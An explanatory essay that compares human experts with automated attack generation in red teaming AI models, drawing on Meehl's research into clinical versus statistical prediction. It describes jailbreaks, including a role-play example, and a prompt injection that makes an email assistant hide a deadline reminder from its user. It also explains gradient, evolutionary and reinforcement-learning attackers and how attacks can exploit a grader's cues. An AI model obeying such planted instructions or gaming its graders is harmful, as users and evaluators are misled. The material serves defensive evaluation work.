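# Human experts and automated attack generation in finding the harms of AI models

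## Red teaming and the two ways of predicting

Red teaming means attacking one's own AI system, or inviting others to attack it, to find harmful behaviour. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, and notes that in AI this often means looking for inputs that bring out undesirable behaviour. Developers use both people and programs for this work, and the question of which parts each does better has a precedent in psychology. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared the predictions of trained clinicians with those of statistical formulas, and began an argument about expert judgment that psychologists were still having four decades later.

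Developers red-team for several reasons. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, put the discovery of new risks first. For example, people testing GPT-4o's speech mode found that the model sometimes answered in an unintended imitation of the user's voice. Testers also probe existing safeguards. Outsiders bring knowledge of medicine, law or regional politics that a developer may lack, and their independence makes the results easier to trust.

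What counts as a harm is partly a matter of decision. A 2023 US executive order, quoted by Ahmad and colleagues, lists harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, and risks of misuse. System cards, in which developers report their tests of a model, are more specific. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 includes election integrity, influence operations and the malicious use of coding agents. Research papers are often vaguer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) complain that studies seldom define the "undesirable behaviour" they try to elicit. They reviewed 160 requests that an earlier study had treated as violations of companies' usage policies, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests under "political activities", they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven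 borderline and two plainly allowed, so a model that answers most of the ten has not necessarily done anything wrong.

A jailbreak is a common kind of attack in which a user's input gets a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. For example, if a developer trains a model not to write jokes mocking a named person, a user might ask for a comedy scene in which a character tells such a joke. This is an attempted jailbreak through role-play, which *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) lists alongside rewording and indirection.

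A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material a model reads, which makes the model act against its user or operator. The victim is usually the user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) give an example in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* A person asks an assistant to check for urgent e-mails, and one message in the inbox, disguised as marketing, contains an instruction to mark a deadline reminder as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant complies, the user doesn't see the reminder and misses the deadline.

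People confuse the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection", as Willison (2024) complained. Wallace and colleagues use "direct" prompt injection for a case in between, where a user's own message tries to override the operator's instructions. The distinction matters in practice because a jailbreak produces text that someone has to read and judge, whereas a prompt injection often produces an action that a simple program can find in a log.

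Both people and programs have been attacking language models in this way since 2022. Early that year OpenAI engaged outside experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2, and its first efforts relied mainly on people, according to its paper *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). In the same year Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack its language models, and Perez and colleagues had one language model write test questions for another. From 2023 researchers added programs that alter a request step by step until the model stops refusing it. By late 2024 OpenAI was training an attacker model with rewards both for succeeding and for differing from its own earlier attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) compared a human competition with automated attacks, but the humans faced a stricter rule, because their attacks counted only if the model also finished its user's task. The security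 company Gray Swan has run a public prompt-injection contest since late 2025, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, an attacker model trained against a varied set of defending models.

### The four tasks

Red teaming includes specifying which harms to look for, generating attacks, judging the results, and estimating the risk that remains. There is no reason to expect either people or programs to be better at all four tasks.

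Red teamers first specify the harms to look for. Ahmad and colleagues recommend starting each area of testing with a question like "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" At OpenAI, internal teams generally set the first priorities because they know the model, and outside experts then broaden or refine them. Red teamers then generate attacks by finding inputs that cause a specified harm. OpenAI's scheme distinguishes between the issue (such as hate speech), a concrete example of it, and the attacks that might elicit that example.

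Judging means deciding whether an attack succeeded or an output is harmful. The grader makes this decision and may be a person, a rule or another model. Judging can send the work back to the beginning, because after a campaign OpenAI has to determine whether a finding breaks an existing policy or shows that the company needs a new one.

The remaining risk is the hardest thing to estimate from red-teaming results alone. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that much red teaming serves as an "existence proof", meaning that one success shows a failure is possible but not how often it will occur. Even a large contest does not establish how often real attacks would succeed. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, participants could read the whole conversation before attacking and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that a real attacker often would not have. The organisers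 therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for that kind of single-turn attack. They add that even a low rate matters once agents process thousands of outside documents and messages a day.

### Attack success rates and repeated tries

Most such estimates start from an attack success rate, and the same evidence can give very different rates depending on what one counts. The rate per attempt is the share of attempts that succeeded. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, where a scenario is a test case with a fixed target system, attacker goal and rule for success. The rate per attacker is the share of attackers who succeeded at least once. If 40 of 100 invited testers break a model, the rate per attacker is 40 per cent, however many tries each of them needed.

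A model's failure rate can be much lower per attempt than per scenario. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues report, Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5 per cent of about 12,000 attempts but in 13 of 37 scenarios (35 per cent). A reader who saw only one of these figures would misjudge the other. On a single page, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports results per scenario when comparing its attacker with people and per attempt when tracking how its defences have improved.

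A rate per scenario also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89 per cent and its rival 31 per cent. The winning method drew 392 responses for each request and submitted the most promising one to the grader, while the rival drew only one. To measure the effect of repetition alone, the researchers gave a small open model, Llama 2 7B, each of the 160 requests mentioned above 50 times, with no attack and with the randomness of its output turned up. The grader judged at least one response a success for 83 per cent of the requests.

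The arithmetic is short. If one try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, n of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one success is about 39 per cent after 100 tries and about 99 per cent after 1,000. It passes 50 per cent at the 139th try. The grader's errors accumulate in the same way, which is why *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) warns that selecting among many responses can amplify false positives. If a grader mistakes one harmless response in 200 for a successful attack, it has a 39 per cent chance of making that mistake at least once in 100 harmless responses.

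Real tries are not independent, so the formula can overstate or understate an attacker's success. It overstates success mainly because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose 1 per cent of tries succeed in half of all scenarios and none succeed in the other half. The average is still 0.5 per cent, but an attacker who makes 1,000 tries at one randomly chosen scenario has only about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The chance does reach 99 per cent if the attacker picks a new scenario for every try. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) makes the same distinction between repeated attempts on one harmful request and attempts on requests drawn at random.

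The contest figures fit that picture. Spread evenly, 12,000 attempts come to about 324 per scenario. With a 0.5 per cent chance of success on each attempt, the formula predicts a success in about 80 per cent of scenarios, but the observed figure was 35 per cent. Some of the gap arises because participants chose where to spend their effort, so the attempts were not spread evenly. Success also rose more slowly than the formula predicts in a separate Gray Swan benchmark. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, the rate would have been 38 per cent with ten and 99 per cent with 100. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows mathematically that the chance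 that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially on any one problem, but the average over a whole set improves much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, when enough of the problems have success chances close to zero.

Learning has the opposite effect. A person or program whose attack fails can read the reply and change the next attempt. Wallace and colleagues tested this by giving a language model attacker the same number of queries either as separate attempts or as one sequence in which it saw the earlier results. The sequence succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of queries. Attackers also reuse their own ideas and each other's, so hundreds of attempts built on one template are closer to a single idea than to hundreds of independent attempts. In the Dziemian contest, a few skilled participants had an outsized influence on the results, and one template, with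 small changes of wording, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

A model's output also varies by chance, so the same attack may succeed on one run and fail on another. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2. With one response per request, a grader that looked at the content of the answers found no successes. With 100 responses per request, the same grader counted a success on half of the requests, though the responses included incoherent and unrelated answers. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the unit counted, the number of tries and the grader.

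### Clinical and mechanical prediction

Meehl distinguished two ways of turning evidence, once collected, into a prediction. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) gives the example of an applicant to dental school. A dean's committee can read the applicant's file, discuss it and predict how the applicant will do. This is clinical prediction, in which people combine evidence in their heads without a fixed rule. A clerk can instead put the same facts into an equation to get a prediction. This is mechanical prediction, which psychologists also call statistical or actuarial, and it includes tables and computer programs as long as the same facts always yield the same prediction.

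The word "clinical" describes how evidence is combined, not what kind of evidence it is. A formula that takes a psychiatrist's impression of a patient as an input is still mechanical, and a committee can predict clinically using only test scores. So a red team that has experts rate outputs on several scales and then adds up the ratings by a fixed rule is predicting mechanically, even though every rating came from a person. Language models are harder to classify. A model that grades outputs is a program, and it may be reproducible with its randomness switched off, but nobody wrote down the rule it uses to weigh different cues, so findings about simple equations may not apply to it.

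The analogy with red teaming also has a limit that affects every conclusion drawn from it, because Meehl asked how to combine a given set of facts into a prediction. Grove and Meehl explicitly set aside the phase of discovery, in which people get their ideas from both experience and statistics, and generating attacks belongs largely to that phase. It is a search, so a failure that takes little effort hardly matters when another try can follow it. An attack generator with a 1 in 200 chance of success on each independent try will more likely than not have found a hole by the 139th, whereas an admissions committee that was right about one applicant in 200 would be worse than useless.

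When colleagues said they used both methods, Grove and Meehl answered that this is impossible when the methods disagree. If the committee and the equation disagree about an applicant, the school cannot both admit and reject, so it has to know which method does better. A red team looking for attacks can run people and programs side by side and keep whatever either finds. The same problem arises, however, when two graders disagree about an output, or when someone has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Research on clinical and mechanical prediction is therefore most relevant to judging results and estimating the remaining risk. It is relevant to generating attacks mainly when each attempt takes a lot of time or money, because the attacker then has to predict which idea is most worth trying next.

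## What research on experts and formulas found

### Meehl's question and a fair test

In 1947, when Meehl gave the lectures behind his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, psychologists disagreed about whether statistics applied to individuals. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued that even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent does not necessarily have an 80 per cent chance of reoffending, because his own life determines what he will do. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered a similar complaint in medicine by arguing that if every patient were unique, doctors could learn nothing from their earlier patients either. Meehl turned the dispute into a comparison of how often clinicians and formulas were right. For example, one could give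 a clinician and a formula the same facts about many prisoners and count how often each correctly predicted whether a prisoner would break the terms of his parole.

A comparison between experts and formulas is fair only if both use the same evidence. Otherwise it may measure who knew more. Someone also has to find out what actually happened, preferably without having seen the predictions. Finally, the formula has to work on new cases. When researchers fit a formula's weights to a set of cases, the weights partly reflect chance patterns in those cases, so the formula looks more accurate on them than it will on new ones. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) lists the usual remedies: testing the formula on a new sample, fixing the weights in advance, or using a sample so large that chance patterns hardly matter.

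Researchers have often broken the rule about equal evidence, nearly always in the clinician's favour. In many studies the clinician saw everything that went into the formula and also had an interview or a longer file. Dawes and colleagues point out that such a study gives a clear result only if the formula wins, because it has done so with less evidence. When the clinician wins, the extra evidence may be the reason, and the formula might have done as well with that evidence added.

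A red team can test graders fairly by giving experts and a rule the same outputs, already classified by a careful panel and not used to build the rule, and counting the errors each makes. Estimates of the remaining risk are much harder to test, because harm after release may take months to appear and the developer may never learn of it. Meehl restricted his question to short lists of possible outcomes, and Recht stresses that Meehl thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. "What could go wrong with this model?" is an open-ended question, so the studies comparing clinicians with formulas do not directly address it.

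### The early contests

The earliest comparison Meehl found dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took the records of 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons and counted how many of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job, each parolee had, giving every factor the same weight. According to Recht, one of the 68 men with at least 16 factors reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

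Prison psychiatrists also predicted how the men would do on parole. By Recht's figures, 51 per cent of the men whom Burgess's count marked as likely violators did violate parole, compared with 30 per cent of the men one psychiatrist picked and 51 per cent of those another picked. Predictions of success were right 86 per cent of the time for the count and 85 and 80 per cent for the psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl summarise the study a little differently, saying the psychiatrists were slightly more accurate than the count on successes and far less accurate on failures. They add that the psychiatrists left many men undecided, whereas the count covered everyone.

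In 1943 Sarbin compared how well college counsellors and an equation predicted students' grades. The equation used only a student's aptitude-test score and high-school record. The counsellors had both of those, plus further tests, an interview, and an eight-page form on matters such as hobbies and whether the student had a quiet place to study. The counsellors predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did and men's grades less well.

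Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia found a much larger gap. Wittman based the weights for the scale's 30 items on a reading of earlier research, not on the patients in the study. Among patients who went into remission, the scale was right in 90 per cent of cases and the psychiatrists in 52 per cent. Among patients who did not improve, the figures were 85 and 49 per cent. Grove and Meehl suspect that the earlier prognoses influenced the staff's ratings of the outcome, which would have made the psychiatrists seem more accurate than they were.

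By 1954, about 20 studies had compared clinicians with formulas. Meehl counted one as a win for the clinicians, but a later correction to its statistics made it a tie. In all the others, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians.

A formula can predict better than a clinician and still be inaccurate. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of 743 parole decisions in Pennsylvania in which the interviewers' ratings had almost no relation to how parolees behaved over the following year. The highest correlation with any of the main outcomes was 0.06, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula that used the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules had a correlation of only 0.22. The study could not test the interviewers' ratings of prisoners who were not released, but there were few of them because the board released about 85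 per cent.

Predictions of violence on a psychiatric ward are harder to check, because staff who expect a patient to become violent take precautions, which can make a correct prediction look wrong. Dawes and colleagues accept that an objection of this kind may hold for a single study, but they reply that a defender of clinical judgment needs a new excuse for each study and usually has no data to support it. The same problem affects red teaming. If testers predict that a model will help with a harmful task and the developer then fixes the model, the absence of later harm is no evidence that the testers were wrong.

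### The meta-analyses

*Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) is the best-known meta-analysis on this question. It pools the results of 136 studies of health and human behaviour published since the 1920s, which contained 617 comparisons between clinicians and formulas. Grove and Meehl had already described its method and main results. Grove took the median difference within each study, converted it to a common scale, and treated small differences as ties. A formula counted as clearly better if, for example, it was right 60 per cent of the time and the clinician 50 per cent. He left out studies in which only the clinicians could decline to make a prediction, since they might have skipped the hardest cases.

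By this standard, formulas were clearly better in 64 studies, clinicians were clearly better in eight, and the two tied in 64. The 2000 paper puts the average advantage of formulas at about 10 per cent. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of studies and clearly worse in 6 to 16 per cent.

Formulas were often better than experts and seldom worse, but about half of the studies had no clear winner, so the popular summary that formulas beat experts is too strong. The ties don't show that the two methods are equally good, because in most of the studies the clinicians had more information. If the methods were equally good, the 72 studies with a clear winner should also have split about evenly, but they split 64 to 8 in the formulas' favour. A split that lopsided would then occur by chance less than once in a billion times, provided the studies were independent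 and researchers had not held back results that favoured clinicians.

Grove and Meehl would count a tie as a win for the formula because it is usually cheaper. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. But their own article also describes a case where the expert was cheaper. A commercial computer report on a personality test cost about $30, while a clinician paid $30 an hour could interpret the same test in 10 to 40 minutes. A formula is cheap to use if it already exists and nobody charges much for it. A red team that faces a new kind of harm may have to build and check one first, which could cost more than asking an expert to judge a few dozen outputs.

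Neither experience nor professional training made much difference to how judges compared with the formulas in Grove's collection, where the judges ranged from people with no experience to medical specialists. This is evidence against another objection, that the studies used poor judges. In a 1965 study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, judges learned immediately whether they had been right on each of 861 trials, and they still did not come close to a formula that gave equal weight to four variables. Some clinicians may well be better than any available formula, but they would need a record of past predictions to show it, and few clinicians keep one.

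The eight studies that favoured clinicians had no obvious feature in common. Grove had hoped to find a field in which clinicians could usefully specialise, and he called the result disappointing. He and Meehl attributed the eight results to chance and to clinicians having more information than the formulas. With only eight studies, the lack of a pattern is weak evidence that no such field exists.

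Later reviews found similar results. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) compiled 48 predictions, mostly from counselling and clinical psychology. Recht reports that statistical methods did better in 52 per cent of them, clinicians did better in 10 per cent, and the two were about equal in 38 per cent.

In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. They compared how strongly formulas' predictions and experts' overall judgments correlated with later results. They gave two estimates for formulas. The higher one assumes that an organisation keeps refining the formula's weights as data come in, and the lower one assumes that it applies the weights from one sample unchanged to the next.

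| What they predicted | Samples | Formula, refined weights | Formula, weights from one sample | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The gap for job performance is large, even though the experts in these studies knew the jobs and organisations concerned. For advancement at work and for academic results other than grades, the formula's advantage disappears under the stricter estimate. The last row is also uncertain because in one of its three samples, with only 38 students, faculty ratings correlated 0.74 with later achievement, compared with 0.54 for the formula. Kuncel and colleagues think the true gaps are probably wider, because they could not correct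 for errors in measuring performance or for employers and universities seeing results only for the people they accept.

The newest synthesis, by Viljoen and colleagues (2025), concerns the risk that offenders will commit further violence. According to Palo Alto University, the researchers registered their plan in advance and found that structured risk-assessment tools predicted better than unstructured judgment. The university also reports that 41 per cent of people whom tools for violent offending classed as high risk went on to offend violently, compared with 9 per cent of those classed as low risk. Some of these tools add up ratings by a fixed rule, while others give assessors a fixed list of factors and leave the final judgment to them. The type of tool made no significant difference to accuracy, so in this field much of the benefit may come from making every assessor consider the same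 factors.

### Collecting evidence and combining it

An expert who makes a prediction from a file has to notice the relevant facts and decide how much each one counts. Sawyer's 1966 review, *Measurement and Prediction, Clinical and Statistical*, separated these two steps. Either a person or a mechanical procedure can collect the evidence, and either can combine it, so a study that compares only "clinicians" with "statistics" may confuse one step with the other. Kuncel and colleagues summarize the reviews since then as showing that people collect information well but are less good at combining several pieces of it into a decision.

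In Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, then usually fatal, pathologists looked at slides of patients' tissue and rated each on nine features they considered important. They also rated the disease's overall severity. The overall ratings had little relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine separate ratings predicted survival modestly but significantly. The pathologists had seen useful information in the slides and lost most of it when they merged it into one number. The formula still needed the pathologists to read the slides.

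Wittman's electroshock scale also relied on clinicians' observations. Some of its items were plain facts, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, but others were highly interpretive, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or "oral" character in the Freudian sense. Even these vague impressions were useful when a fixed scale combined them.

Medicine has some apparent exceptions that fit the same pattern. In a 1989 study of intensive-care patients, a specialist predicted outcomes better than the APACHE-II scoring system. The specialist had examined the patients and taken their histories, and may have noticed things the system did not include. Dawes and colleagues note that a later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival in intensive care better than judgments like the specialist's. They recommend treating an expert's success as a hint about what the formula lacks. If doctors seem to notice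 something useful, researchers can have them record it, add it to the formula and test whether it helps.

Experts often worry that a formula will miss unusual strengths. Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, tested this on his own colleagues. In 1971 he found that a simple formula could have screened out 55 per cent of the applicants a graduate admissions committee considered and later rejected, without losing anyone it accepted. The next year he told the committee that it would see only applicants who passed the formula's threshold, but he secretly included some who had failed it and seemed to him to have a special strength. His colleagues did not notice, and rated none of these applicants highly enough for any chance of admission. For every applicant below the threshold with a particular strength, there was one above it with a comparable strength. The test shows only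 that the formula agreed with the committee, since nobody learned how the rejected applicants would have done.

Sawyer's distinction is a reason for a red team to have experts rate an output on several scales and to combine the ratings with a fixed rule. A chemist, for example, could rate separately whether an answer is correct, how complete it is, and how much it adds to what is in a textbook. If Einhorn's result also holds for red teaming, the separate ratings may contain information that a single overall score loses.

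### Why consistency matters

Recht argues that formulas win almost by definition once both sides accept average accuracy as the measure. Take all the prisoners whose files are identical, and suppose that a share q of them will reoffend. Nobody who has only the files can tell these prisoners apart, so there is no basis for giving them different predictions. A common way to score a predicted probability p is to square its distance from what happened, counting 1 if the prisoner reoffends and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. The average score for the group is

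q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

No predictor can avoid the term q(1 − q), which comes from the uncertainty that remains after reading the files. The term (p − q)² is zero only when the prediction equals the group's actual rate. If q is 0.3, a predictor who always says 0.3 scores 0.21. A clinician who says 0.1 for half the group and 0.5 for the other half is right on average but scores 0.25, and the extra 0.04 comes entirely from giving different answers to the same evidence.

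This argument proves that some formula does at least as well as any clinician who has the same evidence, but not that anyone has found it. Researchers have to estimate q from past cases, and most combinations of facts are too rare for that. As Grove and Meehl point out, ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations. Researchers therefore use simpler formulas, which usually add up the facts with a weight for each. Experiments are needed to find out whether these simpler formulas beat clinicians, so the meta-analyses are still useful despite Recht's claim that the game is rigged.

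### The lens model and models of the judge

Psychologists have a way of measuring where an expert's accuracy is lost. It comes from the work of Egon Brunswik in the 1950s, who compared judgment to looking at the world through a lens of imperfect cues. An experimenter gives an expert many cases, each described by the same cues, and records the expert's judgments and the true outcomes. The experimenter then fits two linear formulas, meaning weighted sums of the cues. One formula predicts the outcomes from the cues. The other predicts the expert's own judgments from the cues and is called a model of the judge. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, use the equation that connects them:

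r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²).

Each term is a correlation:

- r is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- Re is the predictability of the task, the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear formula for them.
- Rs is the expert's consistency, the correlation between the judgments and the model of the judge.
- G is the match between the two formulas' predictions. It is high when the expert gives the cues roughly the right relative weights.
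- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained, which is where any valid insight beyond a weighted sum would appear.

If G is 0.95, Re is 0.7, Rs is 0.8 and C is 0, the expert's accuracy is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.53. The model of the judge is built only from what the experimenter learned from the expert. It uses the same weights as the expert but applies them the same way every time, so its consistency is 1 and its accuracy is higher, at 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67.

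In this example, the expert's inconsistency reduces accuracy more than the slightly wrong weights do. A formula with the best possible weights would reach 0.70. The expert's weights lower that by less than 0.04, and inconsistency lowers it by a further 0.13. The model would stop outperforming the expert only if C were above about 0.31.

In 1970, Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had used personality-test profiles to tell psychosis from neurosis. He built a model of each clinician from that clinician's own ratings. Every model agreed with the psychiatric diagnoses better than the clinician it imitated. By 1981, according to Grove and Meehl, researchers had repeated the result in 15 studies on various tasks, though the gains were small.

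Kaufmann and Wittmann pooled 35 studies with 52 judgment tasks and 1,110 models of individual judges. The models' correlation with the outcome was higher than the judges' by 0.07 on average, and the models did better in 42 of the 52 tasks. The average gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for experts, −0.07 to 0.10, is compatible with no gain. The difference was zero in four weather-forecasting tasks. In one study, clinicians who estimated IQ from inkblot tests beat their models by as much as 0.17.

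Many of these tasks were artificial. Most judges worked from written profiles and never met the people described. Some of the larger gains came from students on tasks such as estimating marathon times or guessing which of two bags a sequence of poker chips had come from. Such tasks probably raise the average gain for novices and provide little evidence about professionals at work.

Measurement error, by contrast, makes the models' advantage look smaller, because noise in the recorded judgments and outcomes lowers the correlations. An earlier meta-analysis by Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann found that correcting for this error increased the advantage. When Kaufmann and Wittmann used the corrected values for 44 of their tasks, the average gain from using a model rose from 0.07 to 0.23. On these tasks experts gained more than novices, both with the correction (0.22 against 0.17) and without it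 (0.13 against 0.02). Novices had gained more in the analysis of all 52 tasks, so it is unclear whether experts benefit less than novices from being replaced by a model.

A model of the judge also reproduces the judge's mistakes about what matters. Kaufmann and Wittmann calculate from Einhorn's 1974 paper on the same pathologists that models of the pathologists predicted survival no better than the pathologists did. The formula that had extracted useful information from their ratings took its weights from the patients' survival. Replacing an expert grader with a program trained to imitate that grader may therefore remove some inconsistency, but it will not correct the grader's mistakes about which outputs are dangerous. Correcting those mistakes requires evidence about real consequences.

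### Why crude weights do well

Dawes showed that formulas do not need exactly the right weights, so they can be useful even where past cases are scarce. In 1974 he and Bernard Corrigan reported that even weights chosen at random did about as well as models of the judge, provided each cue counted in the right direction. Dawes's 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* made the idea famous. An improper linear model is a weighted sum whose weights do not come from fitting the data. The simplest version puts all the cues on a common scale and adds them with equal weights.

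A small calculation shows why this works. Take two cues that correlate 0.5 with each other, and suppose that the best formula gives one of them twice the weight of the other. The correlation between that formula and a plain sum of the cues is

(2 + 1)·√((1 + 0.5)/2) / √(2² + 1² + 2·2·1·0.5) ≈ 0.98.

The plain sum's correlation with the outcome is therefore about 98 per cent of the best formula's. If the best formula's correlation is 0.50, the plain sum's is 0.49. Cases that score high on one cue tend to score high on the other, so changing the weights hardly changes the order of the cases. If the two cues were unrelated, the figure would be about 95 per cent.

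Equal weights also cannot overfit, because they are not fitted to data. In the job-performance studies that Kuncel and colleagues pooled, the average correlation for formulas was 0.47 in the original samples and an estimated 0.40 in new ones. An equally weighted sum does not have this drop, so it sometimes predicts better than a fitted formula when there are few past cases or when the new cases come from a different population.

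Equal weighting still requires experts to choose the relevant cues and to know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Grove and Meehl found that properly weighted formulas did best in their collection and that unweighted sums of raw scores did less well. Those sums differ somewhat from what Dawes proposed, because adding raw scores lets a cue measured in large numbers dominate the total. Equal weights can also fail badly if one cue matters far more than all the rest. For example, a score for dangerous instructions that weighted accuracy and politeness equally would be a poor guide.

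Even so, Dawes's result makes fixed rules practical for red teams, which seldom have hundreds of past cases with known consequences. Experts only have to agree on a few relevant features and whether each one suggests more or less harm. They can adjust the weights later if they get evidence about consequences.

### When the world changes

The meta-analyses mostly cover tasks in which the past resembles the future. Recht warns that formulas become outdated as the population changes, and that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades although they lose their value within years. Defenders of formulas reply that experts' habits become outdated too. Dawes and colleagues add that formulas are easier to update because their errors are on record, whereas few clinicians check their own predictions years later. Meehl's example of a man with a broken leg illustrates a separate problem, which is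 deciding when a rare fact should override the formula.

Kuncel and colleagues argue that a weighted sum stays useful as long as no cue reverses its meaning, and they know of no such reversal in research on hiring. Red teams have less reason to assume that cues will keep their meaning. A job applicant's test score does not normally start to predict bad work because employers use it. But an attacker who learns that a grader treats apologetic wording as a sign of refusal can look for attacks that produce an apology followed by the harmful content. In these outputs, which matter most, the apology accompanies harm instead of refusal, so a grader that always counts it toward refusal will consistently misjudge them.

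## How programs generate attacks

Most automated attackers do more of whatever scores well, so they can find a grader's mistake as easily as a real weakness in the target, without being told which cues the grader relies on. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes their common method as a four-step loop. The program proposes candidate attacks, scores them by trying them on the target, selects the most promising, and updates whatever produces the next proposals. It repeats the loop until an attack works or the budget runs out. A person who tries one wording after another goes through the same steps, but a program can do so thousands of times.

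### Three kinds of search

Gradient methods need access to the target's internal weights. The program starts with a request and a short string of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads. It calculates which changes to the string would make an unsafe reply more likely, makes the best ones, and repeats. Each calculation is a rough guess, because gradients describe the effect of tiny changes and the program can only swap whole tokens. The resulting string usually looks like nothing a person would write. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a well-known method of this kind, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of 20 tokens.

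Evolutionary methods need only the target's replies. The program keeps a pool of earlier attacks with their scores, a language model writes new variants of some of them, and the variants that score well join the pool. In the version that *The Attacker Moves Second* tested, the program sorted attacks into a grid by length and by how unusual they were, and kept only the best attack in each cell, so a long, odd attack didn't compete with a short, ordinary one. The researchers also tried a simpler algorithm with a single pool, and concluded that the choice between such algorithms probably matters little.

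Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train the attacker. A language model receives a goal, writes an attack, gets the target's reply and a score, and tries again. The researchers allowed five tries per session and ran 32 sessions for each test case. Training then adjusted the model's weights to make the behaviour in high-scoring sessions more likely. Unlike the other two methods, this one produces a trained attacker that can be used on new cases, as well as the attacks themselves.

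These methods succeeded in more than 90 per cent of test cases against most of the 12 published defences in the study, although the original reports on most of the defences gave attack success rates near zero. Information about a defence helped the attacker. The evolutionary search beat one defence, which runs the target twice to detect hijacked actions, in 76 per cent of cases without a description of how it worked and in 95 per cent with one. The researchers picked the attack they expected to work best against each defence, so the results show that the defences were weak but cannot be used to rank the three methods.

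### Why the score matters most

If the score is only yes or no and every candidate so far has failed, they all have the same score, even if some came closer to succeeding. The program then has no basis for choosing which candidate to build on, and the loop becomes a random search.

The same problem appears in the arithmetic of a common training method, group-relative policy optimisation. The attacker writes a group of attacks for one request, and each attack gets a reward r, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then pushes the model towards or away from each attack according to its advantage,

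A = (r − m) / s,

where m is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation. (A tiny constant added to s prevents division by zero.) If all the attacks fail, every r equals m, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. With 16 attacks per group and an independent 0.1 per cent chance of success for each, about 98 per cent of groups would be useless in this way.

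A yes-or-no score can still be enough to train an attacker if the target is weak. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an open model with 14 billion parameters to attack a much smaller one, and rewarded it only for success. About 4 per cent of the first attacks in training worked, and 39 per cent of the groups of attacks contained both successes and failures, which was enough for the model to start learning. In three training runs, the share of requests for which the first attack worked against the original version of the target rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

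Attacks on stronger targets need graded feedback. In the evolutionary search, a second language model commented on each failed attack and rated it from 1 to 10. When the defence was a separate detector, the attacker also received the detector's confidence score. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes richer feedback. An attacker model sends a draft attack to a simulator, which runs the company's browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's actions and of its reasoning, which outside attackers do not see.

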